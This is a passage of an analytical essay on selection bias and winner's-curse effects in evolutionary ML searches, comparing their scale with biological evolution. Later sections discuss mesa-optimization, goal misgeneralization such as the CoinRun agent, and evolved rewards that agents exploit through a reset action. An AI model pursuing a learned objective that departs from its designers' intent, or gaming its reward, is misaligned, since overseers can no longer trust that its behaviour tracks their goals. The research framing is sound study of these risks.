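Suppose the true accuracies of 100 architectures have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and training noise has the same standard deviation. Then $h^2=0.5$ and $\kappa_{100}\approx2.5$. The winner scores 0.71 points above the average architecture, but its true accuracy is only 0.35 points above average. The table covers different numbers of candidates and evaluations per candidate.

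| Candidates | Evaluations of each | Measured advantage | True advantage | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

A larger population finds better candidates, but the winner's score also overstates its quality more. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the overstatement grows in the same way when searching over prompts and programs for language models. Averaging $n$ evaluations divides $e^2$ by $n$, which raises the true advantage and lowers the overstatement. The second and last rows both use 100 evaluations in total and find equally good winners, but the overstatement is four times as large when each candidate is evaluated only once. With twice as much noise, repeating the evaluations also raises the winner's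 true advantage from 0.22 points to 0.28.

The real share tends to fall during an evolutionary search because, as the population converges, its members differ less in quality while the noise stays the same. If $s$ drops from 0.2 to 0.1 in this example, $h^2$ drops from 50 to 20 percent.

McAndrews (2026) encountered this noise in *Feedback Over Form* when evolving pipelines of small language models that write a program, run it and try to repair it. In each generation, the search scored 20 pipelines once each on 25 problems, so one lucky answer raised a pipeline's score by four percentage points. The best evolved pipeline solved 106 of 164 problems in a single run of the full benchmark but averaged 98.2 over five runs. McAndrews concludes that single runs inflate scores by 5 to 7 percent and that the search selects lucky pipelines.

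The conclusion about selection is plausible, but the 5 to 7 percent drop does not measure the effect of selection. A single model with no pipeline also fell from 82 to 76.6, although the search had not selected it. An unselected candidate's score from one run should be too low as often as too high, so something else probably contributed to the drop, such as a tendency to record the better runs.

### Noise that all candidates share

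Only noise that differs between candidates affects which one wins. If every candidate answers the same questions, an easy set raises all the scores together and leaves their order unchanged.

Zhang and Zhao audited a model-selection system that had picked its winners on the test data, and measured how much this inflated the winners' scores. They first estimated the bias as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard error of one model's test accuracy and $K$ is the number of candidates. This gave 1.30 percentage points. They then reran the search and recorded each candidate's validation and test scores. The best test score was higher than the test score of the candidate that the validation data would have chosen, but by only 0.11 points after two candidates, 0.13 after ten and 0.27 after 80.

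Zhang and Zhao attribute the difference mainly to the shared test examples. Part of it comes from the formula, which puts the expected maximum of 40 draws at 2.72 standard deviations instead of about 2.16. The 0.27 also compares the winner with a candidate that was already well chosen, while the 1.30 compares it with the average candidate. Finally, few of the searches reached 80 candidates.

A bias of 0.27 points was still enough to matter, because the system's median lead over its better rival had been 0.10 points. In the corrected run, the bias from selecting on the test data was zero on two thirds of the datasets but as high as 3.25 points among the others.

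### Reusing one evaluation set

The formula describes a single round of selection, in which adding candidates never makes the winner worse on average. But a long search on one small evaluation set can make the winner worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this with 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. They adjusted a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to lower its validation error. The validation error kept falling, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as later changes fitted peculiarities of the 64 examples.

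More hyperparameters give the search more ways to get a good score by luck. On most of 13 standard datasets, a classifier with a separate setting for each input feature had a significantly higher test error than one with a single shared setting, even though the two would have been identical if the separate settings had all been equal to the shared one.

Real tuning runs show the problem less often. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalyzed several large collections of runs, almost all equivalent to random search. In 38.5 percent of runs, tuning hardly improved the test score at any point. In about 60 percent of the remaining runs, the final choice was as good on test data as any earlier leader, and in about 10 percent it was worse than the first configuration tried.

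In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied a loop in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. The model's weights stay fixed, so there is an outer loop but no gradient descent. In each of 20 rounds, the model is given its current instructions and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop keeps the best new version if it beats the current one on a selection set, which is the same in every round. Hu and Tang wrote down their plan before the main runs, used eight seeds per setting, and scored the final instructions on 600 held-out questions.

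| Model size and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 selection questions | The same, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, sorting questions by type | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion, sorting questions by type | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, sorting bank customers' messages | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
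| 1.5 billion, school math | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 they were 1 to 5 points too high. The larger set also led to better instructions on only one of the three tasks. Scores were still too high with a newer model that started from good instructions. In four runs on each of two tasks, using 16 questions, scores rose by an average of 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

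#### Harmful changes that look like improvements

The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the current instructions, depending on the setting. Noise does more damage when most changes are harmful. If every rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the error in measuring the change has a standard deviation of 5 points, about 16 percent of rewrites will still look like improvements. Those rewrites will appear to add 2.6 points on average, even though each one lowers accuracy by 5.

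A loop that drew fresh questions in every round would therefore get steadily worse, even though every accepted change would look like an improvement when measured. This is an extreme case, since real rewrites differ in quality and some help.

#### Lock-in

Reusing the questions also causes what Hu and Tang call lock-in. The current instructions won partly because they suited these particular questions, and every later version has to beat their lucky score.

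For example, suppose the current instructions have a true accuracy of 60 percent. On 16 questions they would typically get 10 right, but they got 11. A new version with a true accuracy of 65 percent must now get at least 12 right to replace them. If its answers are independent of the old version's, it will do so 29 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent if the old version had scored 10. One lucky answer therefore blocks many real improvements, though this lock-in also protects the loop from many harmful changes.

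The measurements fit this account. When a change was accepted after an earlier one had been selected on the same 16 questions, its measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points expected with fresh questions. Hu and Tang don't claim to have isolated the cause. When they drew new questions every round, in one setting with three seeds, the final gain did not improve.

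#### Stricter rules for accepting changes

If most changes are harmful, it seems sensible to require more than a bare improvement. With independent noise, the best threshold for a single round is $-\mu e^2/s^2$, where $\mu$ is now the average true effect of a change and $s$ its spread. If changes lower the score by 5 points on average and $s=e$, the loop should accept only measured gains above 5 points.

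In complete runs, none of the rules that Hu and Tang tested beat keeping whatever scored better. With 16 questions, a threshold calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 points worse, and choosing on half the questions and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points worse. Neither difference was statistically significant overall. A standard significance test did much worse on the question-sorting task, by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two model sizes. Stricter rules reject real improvements along with lucky ones, and the eight questions held back for confirmation are too few to confirm much.

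#### How large a reusable set must be

The size of the evaluation set needed depends on how much information the search gets from each score. If a search uses a single score and is told only when a candidate clearly beats the previous best, the set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the set can need to grow faster when there are several criteria and the search can find out which candidate is best under any weighting of them. With enough criteria, the required size grows with the square root of the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 then requires a set ten times as large, rather than twice as large. This is a worst-case result, but it is a reason to be more careful with searches that score accuracy, speed and model size together.

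### Noise, reuse and the wrong measure

A reproducible high score can also mislead if the measure is wrong. Repeating the measurement in different ways helps tell these failures apart.

| Failure | New seeds, same questions | Fresh questions | Direct measure of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in a single run | Advantage shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Overfitting to a reused set | Survives | Shrinks | Shrinks |
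| Real gain on the wrong measure | Survives | Survives | Shrinks or disappears |

In the fairness search by Dushatskiy and colleagues, the networks that gave every photo the same answer belong in the last row. Their fairness scores would have stayed perfect on any number of new photos.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a clearer example of why fresh data do not fix a biased measure. It simulates a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no method can raise employment above the level from random assignment. A common way to evaluate such programs is to train a model to predict each person's chance of finding work in each city, then score assignments by its predictions. In the simulation, this method gave estimated gains of around 60 percent. The paper also constructs cases in which choosing assignments with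 one model and scoring them with another, trained on separate data, does not help, because both models make the same systematic errors. An outer loop that scores candidates with a learned predictor or a language model runs the same risk.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it corrects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate each candidate several times | Noise from training or sampling | Several times the compute |
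| Use a larger evaluation set | Noise from the choice of questions, and overfitting to them | Fewer candidates for the same compute |
| Draw a fresh set each round | Overfitting to one set | More data, and rescoring the current best |
| Remove the oldest candidates | Lucky training runs | Loss of some good candidates |
| Confirm the winner on held-out data | An overstated final score | Data that the search cannot use |

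No remedy in the table corrects a wrong measure.

The simplest way to reduce the luck in a winner's score is to evaluate each candidate several times. McAndrews recommends three to five runs, which multiplies the scoring compute by the same factor. Repeated runs don't reduce overfitting, since they can all use the same questions.

A larger validation set helps with both problems but slows the search. Hu and Tang tested this with GEPA, an existing program that evolves instructions for language models. On the question-sorting task, with 16 validation questions, GEPA's scores showed a gain of 38.8 points when the real gain was 19.2. With 256 questions, the measured and real gains differed by at most 3 points, but GEPA produced only three candidates on the same budget. The real gain was about the same with either set, so the larger one made the score more accurate without improving the result.

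Scoring most candidates roughly can save compute. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that organize a language model's calls and tools. They scored the first ten programs on all 300 questions and later ones on only 60, mostly the same 60 for every program, and then tested the finalists on more questions. This took about half as many evaluations as scoring every program in full, and the final programs were better on average in most settings. Each setting had only three runs, so it is safer to conclude that the savings did no harm.

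Giving all the candidates in a round the same questions makes comparisons between them more precise, and changing the questions each round prevents overfitting from building up. The current best must also answer the new questions, which adds a quarter to the compute if there are four new candidates per round. The evidence that changing the questions improves the final candidate is mixed. It did not help in the one setting Hu and Tang tried, but Schneider and colleagues describe a study by Lévesque on 118 datasets in which changing the split between training and validation data during tuning gave better results on new data.

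Aging takes no extra evaluations, but it filters out only the luck that a child does not inherit when it is retrained. The search for AmoebaNet used the same validation images throughout, so an architecture that happened to suit them could keep winning.

Held-out confirmation takes little compute because only the winner and the starting point need scoring. Hu and Tang scored both on 64 questions not used for selection, which added a tenth to the evaluations of a loop with 16 selection questions. The held-out scores removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the measured gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error was still almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, and reliably measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

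Confirming a winner's score on held-out data is harder when data are scarce. In Lévesque's study, setting aside a set to choose the final configuration gave worse results on new data, presumably because it left fewer examples for training and tuning.

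## The size of these searches beside biological evolution

People usually compare evolutionary searches to natural selection, but by rough counts natural selection has had vastly more candidates, time and computation than any search on a computer.

### Candidates and generations

In the table, a generation is one round of selection. For the two searches that replace candidates one at a time, it is one complete turnover of the population.

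| Search | Source | Candidates scored | Population | Generations | Genotype | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training, translation | Jaderberg and colleagues | 32 models, 6,400 scores | 32 | 200 | 4 hyperparameters, plus trained weights | 32 GPUs, 400,000 steps each |
| AmoebaNet search | Real and colleagues | 20,000 | 100 | 200 | 40 choices | 75,600 GPU-hours |
| AutoML-Zero, pictures | Real and colleagues | Up to $4\times10^{13}$ | $10^6$ to $10^7$ | Up to $4\times10^7$ | Up to 66 instructions, plus Setup | 1.2 million core-hours |
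| Merging, mixing weights | Akiba and colleagues | 1,000 | 9 | 111 | 6 numbers | Over 720 GPU-hours |
| Merging, layer path | Akiba and colleagues | 12,800 | 128 | 100 | 192 on-off choices, plus scaling factors | Not reported |

The translation experiment trained 32 models for 400,000 steps, and a model could copy another every 2,000 steps. That gives 200 rounds and 32 × 200 = 6,400 scores. The image-generation run was about the same size, with 45 models and 200 rounds. Its truncation selection overwrote only the bottom 20 percent of models in each round, so it made at most about 9 × 200 = 1,800 new copies. Other populations in the same paper had between 10 and 80 workers.

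The AmoebaNet search trained 20,000 models on 450 GPUs over 168 hours, using 75,600 GPU-hours, or about 3.8 per model. The population of 100 turned over 200 times, but lines of descent were much shorter than 200 generations. A child must finish training before it can become a parent, and only about 44 consecutive trainings of 3.8 hours fit into 168 hours. A line of networks that trained faster could have had more generations.

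For AutoML-Zero, 10,000 processes each scoring 10,000 programs a second for 432,000 seconds would score $4.3\times10^{13}$ programs. At the lower reported speed of 2,000 a second, the total is $8.6\times10^{12}$. Both figures are probably too high. Duplicate detection made the search four times as fast, which suggests that only about a quarter of the programs were run. The programs in this experiment also trained on 8,000 examples for each of up to ten tasks, so they may have run more slowly than the reported speeds.

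The merging search over mixing weights tested 1,000 candidates, nine per generation, for about 111 generations. Each candidate answered 1,069 questions, which makes over a million answers in total. The compute figure for this search is Mencattini and colleagues' estimate of more than a month on one consumer graphics card, which excludes the training of the source models. Akiba and colleagues put the Japanese training of one source model at more than 10,000 GPU-hours.

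The number of candidates a search scores is a poor guide to how much arithmetic it does. The GPUs in the AmoebaNet search could each do at most about $4.3\times10^{12}$ operations a second, so the whole search used at most about $1.2\times10^{21}$ operations. If a processor core does $5\times10^{10}$ operations a second, AutoML-Zero used about $2\times10^{20}$. AutoML-Zero may have scored two billion times as many candidates as the AmoebaNet search with less arithmetic.

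### How many bits selection can supply

A choice among $n$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 n$ bits of information. In the NASNet space, the $i$th combination in a cell chooses two inputs from $i+1$ available values and two operations from eight. With five combinations per cell and two kinds of cell, the number of possible descriptions is

$$\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{5}(i+1)^2\times 8^2\Big]^2=\big[720^2\times8^{10}\big]^2\approx3\times10^{29}\approx2^{98}$$

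An architecture therefore takes at most 98 bits to describe. The true figure is lower because many descriptions give the same network. For example, swapping the two halves of a combination leaves the network unchanged, and accounting for such swaps removes nearly 10 bits.

Gradient descent set the weights of AmoebaNet-A, which number 469 million in its largest version. At 32 bits each, they can store 15 billion bits, although training may not use all that capacity. The labels on ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training images carry at most about 12 million bits, which is still more than 100,000 times the size of the genotype.

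The two loops also got different amounts of feedback during the search. The inner loop trained each candidate on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, whose labels carry about 150,000 bits. The outer loop received one accuracy figure per candidate, measured on 5,000 images, which carries at most 12.3 bits. The tournament then used only the order of the scores.

Selection adds information to a population by making some designs more common. A tournament that picks the best of 25 designs multiplies a design's expected share of the offspring by at most 25, so it supplies at most $\log_2 25\approx4.6$ bits. In population-based training, a top worker's share of the population doubles on average each round, which is 1 bit per round.

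At 4.6 bits per generation, specifying 98 bits would take at least 21 generations. Lines of descent in the AmoebaNet search were about twice that long, so selection could have determined every choice without exceeding this limit. It probably determined much less, because the scores are noisy and a converged population has few different designs to select from.

The same arithmetic helps explain why evolution beat random search in AutoML-Zero. According to Real and colleagues, a good program for even a trivial task can be as rare as 1 in $10^{12}$, in which case random search needs about $10^{12}$ draws. Finding such a program takes about 40 bits of selection. A tournament of ten supplies at most 3.3 bits, so 12 successful tournaments in a row could be enough if every step toward the program raised the score.

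### Organisms, genomes and generations

Biological populations are much larger. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite estimates that 4 to 6 × $10^{30}$ bacteria and other prokaryotes and about $10^{19}$ insects are alive today. That is over 200,000 times as many insects as programs in AutoML-Zero's upper estimate. They also cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have ever existed, but the low end can't include bacteria, since more than that are alive today.

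The human genome has about 3 billion positions, each holding one of four letters, so it can store about 6 billion bits. That is far too few to list the connections among nearly $10^{11}$ neurons one by one.

How fast selection can add information to a genome depends on how organisms reproduce. If they copy themselves and half of the offspring die in each generation, a type's share of the population can at most double, which is 1 bit. The limit is higher for species with many offspring, at about 10 bits if one in a thousand survives.

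The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated in 1961 that adaptive evolution had accumulated on the order of $10^8$ bits since the start of the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago. This is about 2 percent of the human genome's capacity. At one generation a year, it is a fraction of a bit per generation.

Sexual reproduction can raise the limit a great deal, as the physicist David MacKay showed in a simple model where each gene adds separately to fitness. Suppose a genome has $G$ positions and a typical individual has half of them right. The number of correct positions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{G}/2$ across individuals, and keeping the fitter half raises the average by about $0.4\sqrt{G}$. Mating reshuffles the genes, which restores much of the variation for the next round. With $G=10^8$, selection could correct about 4,000 positions in a generation.

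The benefit of crossover depends on genes contributing separately, which the instructions in a program don't do. Real and colleagues report that early versions of crossover did not help AutoML-Zero.

### Estimates of evolution's computation

The best-known estimate is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used it as one of several guesses at the computation needed to train such a system. It counts the activity of every nervous system since the first neurons:

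$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\times10^{21}\ \text{animals}\times10^{4}\ \text{operations per second}=10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

Cotra's estimate covers about a billion years of evolution and assumes that each animal computed at the speed of a nematode, a tiny worm, because most of our ancestors were probably very small. The total is $10^{20}$ times the upper limit for the AmoebaNet search. A 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI compares this total with the $2.5\times10^{24}$ operations used to train PaLM, a large Google language model of that year. The summary notes that Cotra gave the estimate only 10 percent of the weight in her forecast.

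Shulman and Bostrom had earlier used a different method. They estimated that $10^{25}$ neurons are alive at any time, and that simulating a billion years of them in one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second. The range is wide because a detailed model of a neuron takes billions of times as much computation as a crude one. Their inputs seem to give about $10^{34}$ at the low end, rather than $10^{31}$. Over a year that would be about $3\times10^{41}$ operations, close to Cotra's total.

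Critics have revised Cotra's figure both upward and downward. Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main attempts in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and added two of their own.

| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth, converted at the efficiency of the human body | $2\times10^{40}$ |
| The same, at the efficiency of the human brain | $6\times10^{40}$ |
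| Cotra's count of nervous systems | $10^{41}$ |
| All sunlight reaching Earth, at the physical limit of efficiency (Ege Erdil) | $10^{45}$ |
| Cotra's count, allowing for the chance that Earth was lucky (Erdil) | Up to $10^{47}$ |
| A simulation of every molecule on Earth | $10^{60}$ |

Ahuja and Schmidt prefer $2\times10^{40}$ as an upper bound. This differs from Cotra's figure by a factor of five, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either calculation.

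Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, raised another objection: the count covers only brains, but anyone rerunning evolution would also have to simulate the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt record his correction as an extra $5\times10^{27}$ to $4\times10^{29}$ operations or more, which would hardly change the total. But $4\times10^{29}$ operations spread over $10^{16}$ seconds is $4\times10^{13}$ a second, roughly the speed of one modern graphics card. That seems far too low for a world of $10^{21}$ animals, so the objection may matter more than the table suggests.

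In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the whole forecast and gave the evolutionary figure as $10^{45}$ instead of Cotra's $10^{41}$. It found that the forecast went wrong mainly by underestimating how quickly training methods would improve. The highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out, so the evolutionary estimate had little effect on the predicted date.

### Earth as one successful run

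All these figures describe a single planet where evolution did produce human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom contrast the possibility that most planets with life eventually develop such intelligence with the possibility that only one in $10^{1000}$ does. Anyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where it happened, so we would observe that people evolved in either case. If Earth was very lucky, $10^{41}$ operations were enough only because of that luck, and a rerun of the same size would almost certainly fail.

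Other evidence is less affected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites octopuses, crows and elephants, which developed traits related to intelligence separately from our ancestors. People would exist to ask the question whether or not octopuses had become clever. But these cases provide little evidence about steps that came before their lineages split from ours.

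The conclusion also depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. The self-indication assumption favors theories in which more observers exist, which supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some will object to reaching that view almost without looking at the evidence. Under the main alternatives, they find that the data rule out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence might be hard to evolve.

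Computer searches mostly avoid this problem because researchers can count the failures. In AutoML-Zero, for example, seven of 20 runs did not beat the hand-designed network. A milder form of the problem remains if researchers tend not to publish failed searches.

### What size leaves open

A larger search is not necessarily better, because the evaluations differ so much. Each AutoML-Zero program took a fraction of a millisecond on a processor core, while an AmoebaNet candidate took hours on a GPU and an animal's fitness depends on its whole life. Several evolutionary searches from 2025 and 2026 scored far fewer candidates than AutoML-Zero and used more compute on each. Metoyer's search for rewards tried 120 candidates per method, and Xu and colleagues trained a language model with eight workers.

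Engineers can also leave out much of what evolution had to do. Shulman and Bostrom note that computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells. Much natural selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep arising. They think that avoiding such waste could cut the search by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and see no good way to narrow the range. The choice of search space matters as well, since random search did well in the NASNet space but failed in AutoML-Zero's.

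An animal's environment includes other evolving animals. Predators and their prey both improve, so the test each faces keeps changing and can keep getting harder. Most of the computer searches scored every generation on the same data. Capture the Flag was an exception, because the agents' opponents came from the same population and improved along with them.

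## What the cases show about selection at two levels

The eight searches in the table differ in where they place selection around learning. Most of their failures came from how the outer loop measured fitness. For example, short intervals between comparisons favored candidates that improved quickly, and scoring on a few random seeds favored candidates that got lucky.

| Case | Inner loop learns from | Outer loop scores | Offspring inherit | What misled or exploited the score | Gain over random search |
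|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training, DeepMind Lab | Game reward | Recent average reward | Trained weights and hyperparameters | Settings that pay off quickly | 106 against 93 percent of human score |
| Capture the Flag | Evolved rewards for 13 events | Winning | Trained weights, rewards, hyperparameters | Nothing reported | No random-search control |
| Drives in MiniGrid | Evolved reward plus task reward | Success rate during training | The reward's 12 numbers | Lucky seeds | None on training tasks; some on a new task |
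| AmoebaNet | Classification loss | Accuracy after 25 epochs | Architecture | Lucky training runs | Significant but modest |
| AutoML-Zero | Whatever update the program computes | Median accuracy over several tasks | Program | Stored answers; constants that fit only small tasks | Fivefold on easy tasks; random search failed on hard ones |
| Lion | Training loss | Results on small tasks | Program | Overfitting to small tasks | Random search found nothing as good as AdamW |
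| Running cheetah | Reward in each episode | Total reward over ten episodes | Starting weights (Baldwinian) or trained weights (Lamarckian) | Nothing reported | No random-search control |
| Merging for Japanese math | Nothing further | Correct answers in Japanese | Distribution over six numbers | Questions the source models had memorized | No random-search control |

Evolution's lead over random search was clearest in AutoML-Zero and the search that found Lion, where nearly all random programs are useless. Three of the eight cases have no random-search control, including Capture the Flag, the largest experiment with evolved rewards.

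### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection from the effect of what happens between parent and offspring. Suppose each candidate has a trait $z$, such as its score, and leaves $w$ offspring, whose trait differs from the parent's by $\Delta z$ on average. With bars for population averages, the average trait changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

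The selection term is the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring, which is positive when candidates with more of the trait leave more offspring. The transmission term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, with each parent counted once per offspring.

Take two workers in population-based training with scores of 1 and 3. The program overwrites the weaker one with a copy of the stronger, so they leave 0 and 2 offspring, and each copy then gains 1 point from training. The average number of offspring is 1, so

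$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)=\frac{0\times1+2\times3}{2}-1\times2=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]=\frac{0\times1+2\times1}{2}=1$$

The average score rises from 2 to 4, with half of the increase coming from selection and half from training. Changing what happens between parent and offspring affects only the transmission term.

| What happens | Selection | Transmission | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamarckian copying, training adds 1 | +1 | +1 | 4 |
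| Baldwinian inheritance, the program discards the training gain | +1 | 0 | 3 |
| Both workers were equally good, and children train from scratch | +1 | −1 | 2 |

The last row shows the winner's curse. The score of 3 was luck, so the children fall back to 2 on average and the apparent gain disappears.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any selection scheme and cannot predict which candidate will win. But it shows that selection can change a trait only if the candidates differ in that trait and those differences correlate with their number of offspring.

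### Inner objectives that differ from the fitness

An outer loop can produce agents whose inner objective differs from the fitness they are selected on. In Capture the Flag, the program selected agents for winning, but each agent learned from its own table of rewards for game events. The simulated bird ate the most worms when its reward was mostly for actions it had not taken recently. An agent's number of offspring depends on its performance, whatever reward it learned from, so any reward that leads to good performance can spread.

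The difference does no harm as long as a high inner reward goes with high fitness. In Metoyer's reset test, agents earned an average of 0.592 per episode from the evolved reward without the reset action and 0.637 with it, close to the maximum of 0.640. But with the reset action, their success on the task, which the search had scored, collapsed.

In all these cases, the designers wrote the reward into the genotype as numbers that anyone can read. None of the experiments tested whether a network's weights had come to encode a goal different from the reward it trained on. Much of the dispute about AI training concerns such goals.

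### Traits that pay after learning

Selecting networks after they learn can favor a worse starting point. Suppose one network starts with a score of 3 and learns nothing, while another starts at 2 and gains 2 from learning. The second finishes with the higher score, 4 to 3, and produces both offspring. In the next generation, the average starting score falls from 2.5 to 2, while the average gain from learning rises from 1 to 2.

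The networks evolved by Midler and Pan Vazquez changed in this way. They learned their task in about a tenth as many passes over the data but did no better before training. The cheetahs that had to alternate between running forward and backward also evolved higher learning rates under Baldwinian inheritance.

Some evidence suggests that not every such result reflects faster learning. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) cites a study of MAML, the gradient-based method that Fernando and colleagues used for comparison. In that study, removing almost all of the inner loop's computation left performance about the same, so much of MAML's benefit there must have been present at the starting point. The alternating cheetahs are stronger evidence of learning, since no fixed behavior suited both directions.

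To be selected, a trait also has to improve performance within the training time that the score covers. This is why population-based training cut learning rates too early and why the AmoebaNet search may have favored wide, shallow cells.

### Failures that were absent during selection

Metoyer's reset test is the clearest evidence that selection protects only against failures that occur while it is running. Worse, selection seems to have made pressing the reset more rewarding. The first press earns a quarter of the sum of the reward's four weights. The random candidates had weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, so the reward for a first press would have averaged zero and been negative for half of them. The press earned 0.64 under the CMA-ES winner and would have earned about 0.18 under the random-search winner.

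Positive weights helped agents learn the tasks, so selection probably favored them and thereby raised the payoff of an exploit that never came up during selection. Among the random candidates, those with a positive weight on doors had an average fitness of 0.204, compared with 0.068 for the rest. In terms of the Price equation, vulnerability to the reset covaried positively with the number of offspring.

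Correlations can also help the designers. The merged Japanese model improved at reading comprehension, which its search did not score, and the networks from Dooley and colleagues' fairness search had smaller gaps by race and age as well as by sex. An outer loop can therefore improve or damage abilities it never measures, so the designers have to test those abilities separately.

Selection removes a failure only if some candidates avoid it and those that have it leave fewer offspring. In the fairness search by Dushatskiy and colleagues, networks that gave every photo the same answer were present throughout, but the fairness score rewarded them.

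### Evolution as an analogy for training AI

Writers on AI risk have long used evolution as an example of what training might produce. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gave the idea its standard form. Gradient descent searches for weights that give a low loss. Some of the resulting models might themselves be optimizers, meaning that they search for ways to reach an objective of their own, which might differ from the loss. In the same way, evolution selected for reproduction and produced people, who plan and pursue goals, but mostly not the goal of having as many descendants as possible.

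Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the example at the center of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* paraphrases their claim as follows: knowing how a mind evolved or trained tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. Their examples include a taste for sucralose, which has no calories, and sex with contraception. The argument has four premises:

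1. A search that judges candidates only by their behavior can produce a system with an objective of its own.
2. Several objectives can lead to the same behavior during the search, so the search may settle on the wrong one.
3. The objectives come apart when conditions change or the system gains new options.
4. Training an AI by gradient descent is enough like evolution for the other premises to apply.

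The cases support the middle two premises for outer loops. During Metoyer's search, rewarding an agent for meeting its needs had the same effect as rewarding it for resetting them, because no reset existed. In AutoML-Zero, a learning rate computed from the length of a vector worked as well as a constant until the vectors got longer. As for systems having their own objectives, the cases show only that an outer loop can fill in a reward where people have made a place for one.

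There is also direct evidence from gradient descent. *IABIED Book Review* (McAleese, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment with the game CoinRun, in which an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. The experiment is better evidence about ordinary training than any of the evolutionary cases because it had no outer loop.

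#### Algorithms written by people

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes rejects the fourth premise. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a person. He argues that the analogy holds only if an automated search finds the AI's algorithm and does most of the design work, and the algorithm then runs without further help from the search. He excludes hyperparameter and architecture search because they adjust a few readable settings in an algorithm that people wrote. That excludes population-based training, AmoebaNet and the search over mixing weights. He prefers to compare the genome to a programmer's code, and learning during a person's life to training.

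His main reason is that automated design suits algorithms that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms are slow to run and fairly simple. A search that waits weeks for each result gets only dozens of bits of information, too few to design a new learning algorithm. The cases fit this argument well. The AmoebaNet search made at most 98 bits' worth of choices, and AutoML-Zero could search whole programs only because each one trained on tiny tasks in a fraction of a millisecond.

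Another of Byrnes's premises has weakened since 2021, when he wrote that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm and that he knew of no automatically designed one with state-of-the-art results. Lion later set a record on an image benchmark, and the rule discovered by Oh and colleagues surpassed existing ones on Atari. Metoyer also cites a 2020 search that produced two curiosity algorithms that matched or beat published ones. People still did much of the design, since Lion's search started from AdamW and researchers simplified the result. AlphaEvolve fits neither side of his contrast, because a language model writes the changes but they remain readable code.

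Byrnes identifies the weakest point in his argument as the possibility that training might produce a model that already knows a great deal and can also keep learning without the outer algorithm. He doubts this because the more a model knows at the start, the less pressure there is on it to learn. The Baldwin-effect experiments suggest a partial answer. When the tasks vary enough, stored knowledge cannot solve them and selection favors learning, as happened in AutoML-Zero when the search went from one task to a hundred. The evolved sine-wave network had some of both, since it initially produced a typical wave and quickly adjusted it. But this is very little knowledge, and it is unclear whether the same approach would work for a model that knows most of what is in books.

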